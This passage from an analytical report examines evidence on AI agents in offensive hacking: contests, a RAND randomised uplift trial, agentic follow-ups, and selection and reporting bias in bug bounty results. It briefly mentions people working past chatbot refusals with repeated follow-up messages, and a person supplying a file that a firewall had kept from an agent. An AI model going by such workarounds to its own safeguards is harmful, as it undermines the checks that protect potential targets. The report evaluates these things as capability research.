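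The human contribution was therefore 800 points, or two of the five challenges that the agent had failed alone. One was the reverse engineering challenge that all 12 configurations and 42 of the 43 human teams had missed. It involved a program with a graphical window, which the agent kept trying to run on a computer without a display. A person with reverse engineering experience helped in three ways:

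1. They told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to examine its code.
2. They supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had prevented the agent from downloading.
3. Once the agent had understood how the program decrypted the flag, they told it to look at more of the code, where it found the remaining step.

The first and third interventions required judgement about which approach was promising, while the second required only access to a file. The agent might have needed less help with a display and an open internet connection, so some of the 800 points may reflect how its computer was set up.

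The comparison has other weaknesses. The developers knew their agent well and could focus on the five challenges they knew it had failed. The agent also got another attempt at each challenge with help, but no equivalent extra attempt without it. Since it had already failed up to three times, luck alone is unlikely to explain both solves, but it can't be ruled out.

Lin and colleagues asked the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS to find four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave it five levels of help, with up to two hours per level. The agent found three of the flaws with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints, two with low hints, none with general information, and one when told only which machine to examine. It found each flaw with at least one level of help.

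Lin and colleagues inferred that the agent struggled to recognise where a flaw might be, because it could usually exploit the flaw once told what to look for. This fits the pair-hacking result. But the researchers wrote their hints after the professionals had found the flaws, so the hardest part was already done. A person who doesn't know the answer would have to guess which of 8,000 machines to examine more closely, and some of those guesses would waste the agent's time.

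These tests suggest that a skilled person can help an agent by choosing where it looks and stopping it when an approach isn't working. They don't show how often a person would get those decisions right during an ordinary search.

### A randomised trial of AI assistance

In the student contest, participants chose whether to join the study and how much to use the assistant. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI access at random. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned half of 157 participants, who included novices and people with technical backgrounds, to work with AI tools and half to work without them. Participants attempted three chains of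 hacking tasks, each leading to a complete attack.

The trial measured how much AI improved people's performance, and most of the estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

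A result that isn't significant doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without. If roughly half of them completed the chain, the difference between the groups would need to be about 22 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for significance. An 18-point gain would be important in practice but would not be statistically significant. The harder chains provide little evidence about uplift because people in both groups failed.

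The kind of AI also matters. Participants used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. In the student contest, refusals were concentrated among novices, who worded their requests badly. People who had to argue with a chatbot and copy its commands by hand may have used little of what the models could do.

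In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to newer agents. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and simple instructions that contained almost no security knowledge. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

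The researchers changed both the model and the way it worked, so this was not an additional arm of the trial. Part of the gain came from the newer models, and part from letting the agent run its own commands. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that an earlier model had left on a target system, which saved time and money. Some of the reported times and costs may therefore be lower than they would have been from a fresh start.

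Even so, the follow-up leaves little for people to add on these tasks, because a person can't raise the number solved if the agent solves every challenge. The only work left for people was dealing with processes that had stopped responding, a problem similar to the disk and memory problems that ended some runs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Without that help, the agent might have failed some challenges.

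The tasks were also easier than real targets in that nobody defended the systems. Sperisen and colleagues recommended that future tests include active defenders. Agents have since improved on undefended systems. In 2026, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

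### How the trial compares with contest records

The trial and its follow-up are consistent with the main pattern in the student contest, where people who used AI as a chat assistant often failed at hard tasks, but agents that could run commands solved many of them alone. A small uplift from a chatbot in 2025 doesn't contradict the high contest ranks of agents, because ranks depend on what the agent can do, while uplift also depends on how well people use the AI.

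Results differ on who benefits most. In the trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, although the difference was not significant. Tang and colleagues found that AI experience sometimes made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. In their study, 64% of participants with little hacking experience but strong AI skills still reached intermediate or high scores. By contrast, IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports Hack The Box data from Neurogrid that show large gains for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones.

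That comparison covered 120 teams with agents and 958 without. But teams chose whether to enter with an agent, so the weaker teams in the two groups may have differed in skill, effort or reasons for entering. For example, some may have been developers trying out an unfinished agent. RAND's comparison between people with and without AI is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned, but it tested chatbots, while Hack The Box's teams used agents. The difference between novices and experts could depend on the tool. A chatbot can explain a basic step that a novice is missing, but an agent that takes the basic steps itself may benefit more from someone who notices when it makes a mistake.

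## How selection and reporting bias limit the evidence

Bug bounty programs lack the random assignment that RAND used, so a published total depends on skill but also on which targets operators chose and which results they published.

### When the choice of targets reverses a comparison

Suppose an agent and a group of people each test 1,000 targets, but the agent's are mostly easy and the people's are mostly hard.

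| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy targets tested | 900 | 100 |
| Success rate on easy targets | 10% | 15% |
| Hard targets tested | 100 | 900 |
| Success rate on hard targets | 1% | 3% |
| Total successes | 90 + 1 = 91 | 15 + 27 = 42 |

The people are better at both kinds of target, but the agent has more than twice as many successes. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because the agent mostly tested targets where success is common.

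Applying both sets of success rates to the same list of targets removes the effect. On 500 easy and 500 hard targets, the agent would succeed 55 times and the people 90 times. The people would succeed 138 times on the agent's list, and the agent would succeed 19 times on the people's list. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as software does.

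This correction requires data on failures as well as successes. In the example, the failures are the 909 targets where the agent found nothing and the 958 where the people found nothing. Outcome counts omit failures because nobody submits a report about a website that seemed secure. Someone also has to sort the targets into easy and hard before the test, because otherwise a target may be labelled easy only because somebody succeeded there.

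Test results can depend heavily on the choice of targets. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. The agents exploited 61.1% of a curated set of flaws but none of the flaws from real incidents. Part of the gap came from stricter conditions in the second test, which gave no hints and required the attack to make a net profit. The models also ranked differently on the two datasets.

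Bug bounty researchers were choosing easier targets long before AI agents existed. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. The chance of finding another flaw in a program fell quickly after launch, so researchers had a strong incentive to move to new programs, where easy flaws remained. The study had no data on how long researchers spent, so it could not measure successes per hour.

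For the same reason, FireCompass sent its agent to newly published targets first. Comparing its results with those of a researcher who has worked on one old program for years would partly measure the difference in the programs' ages.

Shinobi began with public programs and received invitations to private ones as its results came in. Private programs have fewer competitors, so an operator's later results may improve even if its agent does not.

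### Programs and flaws that agents don't attempt

Some bug bounty programs ban automated tools, so an operator who follows the rules can't run an AI agent on them, though a person working by hand is unaffected by the bans. In pwnkit's audit of 590 HackerOne programs, 455 were accepting reports, and 231 of those paid bounties. Of those 231, 59 (26%) banned automated tools and 172 did not.

The direction of this bias is unclear. A company might ban automated tools because scanners have already found most of its simple flaws, which would make the programs that still allow them easier for agents. Or it might ban them because its systems are fragile, which would keep agents from some easy targets. pwnkit classified the policies with a keyword search and has not released its data, so nobody else can check which explanation fits better.

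Smaller technical details also affect which programs an agent tests. pwnkit found 23 paid programs that had no usable targets in HackerOne's machine-readable list because the programs described their scope only in the policy text. An agent that relies on the list will skip these programs, but a person can read the policy.

New platform rules also change who takes part. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models the measures that platforms have introduced against spam. In the model, these measures burden researchers, so fewer participate. The paper concludes that companies can't win them back just by raising bounties, but this relies on earlier research that found bounty size has only a weak effect on the number of reports.

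Operators also choose which kinds of flaw to look for. XBOW's reports mostly covered kinds that its validators can test, and this selection can make the human contribution look smaller than it is.

Suppose a website has 60 flaws that software can confirm and 40 that someone can confirm only by knowing what the company intended:

| | Agent alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 flaws that software can confirm | 30 | 32 | 2 |
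| 40 flaws that require knowledge of the company | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| All 100 flaws | 34 | 52 | 18 |

An operator that tests only for the first kind would measure a human contribution of 2, although the figure for the whole website is 18. The 2 is accurate for those 60 flaws but misleading when applied to hacking in general.

### Findings that staff discard

XBOW's 433 accepted reports could have come from 1,100 candidate findings or from 10,000, because the company hasn't published the number. It submitted about 1,060 reports in either case:

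| Candidate findings | Discarded before submission | Accepted by programs | Precision before human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 40 | 433 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 8,940 | 433 | 4% |

The public record would be the same in both cases, even though the staff discard about one finding in 27 in the first and nine in ten in the second. Without the staff, the programs in the second case would receive more than nine times as many reports. If each finding takes five minutes to review, the staff spend about 92 hours in the first case and 833 in the second.

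Precision here means the share of candidate findings that programs accepted or would have accepted. The table assumes that staff never discarded a finding that a program would have accepted. If programs would instead have accepted everything the staff discarded, precision would be 43% with 1,100 candidates and 94% with 10,000. The true precision is probably closer to the table's figures, but staff do sometimes hold back real flaws, as Shinobi's did with most findings below high severity.

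XBOW's statements support different estimates of how many candidates its staff reviewed. De Moor's false-positive rate of 0 to 10% implies no more than about 1,180. But XBOW also claimed in a June 2025 post that the agent had reported "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" in bug bounty programs, though it counted only about 1,060 submissions in the same post. If the staff had at least 2,000 validated findings to choose from, the precision before review was at most 22%, again assuming that they discarded only bad ones. "Thousands" may just be loose wording.

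### Which results become public

Programs decide which reports the public can read. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) collected about 124,000 vulnerabilities that HackerOne listed publicly between 2014 and 2021, around 20% of those the platform handled. Companies may refuse to disclose an embarrassing flaw, or one that hints at others in the same system.

A nonrandom 20% sample allows only very wide estimates. Suppose 30% of the public vulnerabilities are access-control flaws. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the hidden ones are, to 86%, if all of them are. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), which studied more than 100 disclosed HackerOne reports about one type of access-control flaw, acknowledges that its sample contains too many companies that make developer tools and too few in finance and health care.

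Invalid reports are especially hard to find. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) used a dataset of 8,542 valid and 1,400 invalid HackerOne reports, so 14% were invalid. The rates for whole platforms before AI agents were much higher:

- Laszka (2016) cites a figure of 54% for all HackerOne submissions before the platform began a clean-up in 2015, and 34.5% for Bugcrowd's public programs between January 2013 and June 2015.
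- HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* gives 28%, counting reports closed as Not Applicable or Spam, after the company's measures had cut the invalid share by about half.

If 28% was the true rate for the period of the dataset, a valid report was about 2.4 times as likely to be included as an invalid one. This is a rough estimate because the definitions and dates don't match exactly. Before language models played a role, HackerOne halved its share of invalid reports by changing its rules, so an improvement in 2026 would not necessarily come from better tools.

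Operators also introduce selection bias when they decide whether to publish any results. Suppose 20 operators have equally good agents, each sends 100 reports, and every report has a 30% chance of acceptance. Luck alone would give the best operator about 39 accepted reports. If only the five most successful operators published, the average published acceptance rate would be about 36%, and readers would overestimate how well agents do. The bias would be larger if the agents differed in quality.

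Operators that publish no results haven't necessarily failed, though. pwnkit had not sent any reports through its submission system when it published its audit, and it promised not to claim a success rate until it had a real one. Other operators may need a customer's permission to publish or see no reason to show competitors their results.

Leaderboards allow a different kind of selection, because HackerOne recalculates its rankings every day and an operator can publish a screenshot from its best one. Suppose an account moves at random between first and twentieth place each day. It has a 15% chance of being in the top three on a given day, but an 80% chance of being there at least once in ten days. If the operator can also choose among three boards that change independently, the chance rises to 99%. Real rankings move more slowly, so ten days in a row provide fewer than ten independent chances,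 but an operator can choose from about 90 days in a quarter and from many boards.

FireCompass published its peak ranks. Its press release also included a first place on a leaderboard for one category of flaw, but its longer account omitted that ranking. An average rank over the whole quarter, on a leaderboard chosen in advance, would have been more informative.

Most of these operators also sell products or services. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, observe that headlines about AI and vulnerabilities emphasise capability and rarely cover costs and incentives. FireCompass's press release put the ranking and the $5,000 budget in its headline and the 12.7% acceptance rate in a list further down. It also quoted two supporters, an adviser to the company and an executive at its investor. The rank was the reason for the announcement, but the longer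 account advised buyers not to judge such a tool by its rank alone.

Commercial motives are more likely to influence which results become public and which get the most attention than to make the numbers false. FireCompass and XBOW both published unflattering outcomes they could have kept private.

### Missing engineering hours and changing models

Published costs usually cover computing and sometimes review, but not the engineers' time. FireCompass's $15,000 quarter is an example. Suppose that building the agent cost $300,000:

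| Share of the engineering cost counted | Total cost | Cost per accepted report |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $790 |
| 5% | $30,000 | $1,580 |
| All | $315,000 | $16,580 |

No single row is correct for every purpose. FireCompass also uses the system in the product it sells, so charging the system's whole cost to one bug bounty campaign would be unfair. But leaving that cost out suggests that anyone with $5,000 a month could get the same result, when someone starting from nothing would first have to build such a system or buy access to one.

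Reports also take up the time of the people who receive them. Pesoli and Errico argue that the bottleneck now includes checking, ranking and fixing flaws as well as finding them. If each of FireCompass's 150 reports took a program's staff one hour, they spent almost eight hours for each report they accepted.

Model changes also make an operator's record harder to interpret. FireCompass sends each task to whichever model currently does it best and adds new models as they come out. Suppose programs accept 20 of an operator's 100 reports in April and 40 of 100 in June, after the operator switches to a better model and hires a second reviewer in May. The combined acceptance rate of 30% matches neither month, and the increase could come from the model, the reviewer or both. To separate the two effects, the operator would also need results for the new model with one reviewer and the old model with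 two.

### What the published numbers can still establish

Some quantities have firm limits even when data are missing, and pending reports are the simplest case. If an operator sent N reports, and programs have accepted A of them and not yet decided on P, the final accepted share must be between A/N and (A + P)/N, provided that programs don't reverse earlier decisions. For FireCompass, the range is 19/150 to 37/150.

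Programs sometimes reverse a Triaged status, so a stricter lower limit counts only Resolved reports. The table gives both limits for operators that published enough detail. For XBOW, the total is the stated 1,060, and the roughly 16 reports without a listed outcome count as pending.

| Operator | Resolved only | Accepted so far | If programs accept every open report |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 12.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
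| FireCompass | 4.0% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Thacker | Not published | Not published | 61.1% |

Thacker combined accepted reports with those still in review, so his figures give an upper limit on how many were accepted but no useful lower limit. If Triaged reports count as accepted, the ranges for XBOW and FireCompass don't overlap, so XBOW had a larger accepted share however programs decide the remaining reports. The difference may come from their targets, dates or review policies.

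We can narrow the estimate by assuming that programs will accept pending reports at the same rate as decided ones, which would make FireCompass's share 14.4% (19/132). But pending reports may be harder to judge or belong to slower programs, so their acceptance rate could be higher or lower.

The share of reports that describe a real flaw has wider limits, because some of FireCompass's 58 duplicates may repeat invalid reports. The share is 12.7% if no duplicate describes a real flaw and programs reject every pending report, and 63.3% if every duplicate does and programs accept every pending report. FireCompass's own figure of 51.3% assumes that every duplicate describes a real flaw. All these limits leave out Informative reports, some of which may describe real flaws in products that a program excludes.

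Bug bounty records set no such limits on the human contribution, because operators publish the team's result but not the agent's result alone. If XBOW's agent alone would have earned 100 accepted reports, people added 333 to reach the team's total of 433. If it would have earned 433, they added nothing, and if it would have earned 600, they reduced the total by 167. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, because collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

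Knowing the total number of flaws makes it possible to bound the human contribution. If a human-agent team finds 31 of 40 flaws planted in a test system, the agent alone would have found between 0 and 40, so the humans added between 31 − 40 = −9 and 31 − 0 = 31 flaws. That range is too wide to be of much use.

Research on human-AI teams doesn't support the assumption that people never make the result worse, so we can't use it to narrow the range by raising the lower limit to zero. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which such teams performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the paper's own model, a person who combines the evidence perfectly never does worse than either source, but a person who misjudges how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own can make a good AI's answers less accurate.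 A bug bounty reviewer could do the same by rejecting a real flaw that they fail to reproduce.

### Ways to estimate the missing result

Some researchers have drawn causal conclusions from bug bounty data by finding a date when one important thing changed. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's July 2024 decision to raise its highest rewards by up to 200%. They counted the distinct vulnerabilities reported to Google each month from January 2023 to December 2024, and used two other Google programs whose rewards had not changed for comparison.

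After the increase in rewards, Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month in the affected program, a rise of roughly 37%. The evidence that higher rewards caused the rise in the total was inconclusive, but the number of high-value vulnerabilities increased. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly because AI tools became common in 2025, which would have added a second possible cause.

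A similar study of human review would need a platform that stopped requiring review on a known date for some programs and kept the requirement for others. HackerOne has required review since February 2025, so its data contain no such change. The release of a new AI model has a clear date, but people everywhere get the model at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. A study of a model release would also measure the effect of a better model rather than the effect of the people.

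Another method is to repeat some of the work without the people. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covers the case where an organisation sees only the joint result of a person and an agent. It starts with a small pilot set of tasks that the person, the agent and the team have all attempted, and the results help choose which other tasks to repeat with the person alone or the agent alone on a limited budget. In all six clinical settings it examined, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, so the human contribution was negative.

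Estimating the human contribution in bug bounties requires repeating only the agent-alone runs, which are usually inexpensive. Suppose a human-agent team tests 1,000 targets and finds a valid flaw in 100. The operator then runs the agent without help on 200 of the targets, chosen at random, and it succeeds on 14 (7%). At that rate, it would have succeeded on about 70 of the 1,000, so the human contribution is about 30 targets. Because the estimate relies on a sample of 200, the plausible range is about −5 to 65. Without the repeats, the contribution could have been anywhere from −900 to 100.

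If a company fixes a flaw before a repeat run, the agent can't find it and will look worse than it was. To avoid this, the operator could run the unaided agent at the same time as the team or test both on a saved copy of the software. The operator would also have to keep the two runs separate, since agents sometimes use progress that an earlier run left behind. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running an agent several times on each task and reporting how much the results vary, because the same agent can reach quite different conclusions from the same starting point.

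### A record that would remove most of these problems

Most of the missing information already exists while an operator is working, but nobody collects it in one place. A useful record would contain at least the following:

| What to record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Every target tried, including those with no findings, sorted by difficulty in advance | Success rates, and comparisons on the same mix of targets |
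| Every candidate finding, with the validator's result and the staff's decision | Precision before and after human review |
| Human minutes spent on building, choosing targets, steering, checking and reporting | Costs that include labour, and an idea of where people helped |
| The model version and any change to the tools or instructions, with dates | Separate results for each version of the agent |
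| A start date, an end date and the measures to publish, all fixed in advance | Protection against peak ranks and unpublished failures |

The list of candidates would solve most of the hidden-filtering problem, because it shows what the agent would have submitted without review. Someone would still have to decide which discarded findings were real, but checking a sample would be enough. If an independent expert checked 400 candidates chosen at random from 10,000 and found that 16 were real (4%), the true share would probably lie between 2% and 6%, far below 39%. At ten minutes a finding, the check would take about 67 hours.

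The list wouldn't show the effect of people steering the agent during a run, because their hints change which findings exist. To measure that effect, the operator could assign each target at random to the agent alone or to the agent with a person. Random assignment would also prevent staff from helping only on targets that already looked promising. To measure uplift as well, the operator would need a third group, in which people work without the agent.

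Only operators can record candidate findings and working hours, and some already record much of this. FireCompass logs every action its agents take and the final outcome of every report, so publishing the number of findings its reviewers rejected would require little extra work. But operators also have the strongest commercial reasons to leave out bad results, and nobody outside a company can check a log it edits in private.

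Platforms such as HackerOne see every report an account submits, including the rejected ones. They could publish outcome counts for all business accounts, which would prevent operators from publishing only their successes. They can't see targets where an agent found nothing, or findings that staff deleted before submission. Organisations that receive reports also lack the history behind each one, though at least some hold large, well-labelled collections of outcomes. Elastic, for example, tested its AI triage system on 3,300 real reports.

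Contest organisers have the most control. They could give the same challenges to people alone, agents alone and agents under human supervision. They would know every planted flaw and could record every human intervention. The results would apply only to contest challenges, though, not to companies' live websites.

For live websites, a platform and an independent research group could do the work together. An operator would register its period and measures before starting, then send its logs to the researchers during the run so that later changes would be visible. The platform would supply the outcome of each report. To protect customers, the researchers could replace target names with codes and publish only totals. HackerOne could require this of any business that wants a place on its leaderboards, since a high rank is valuable publicity.
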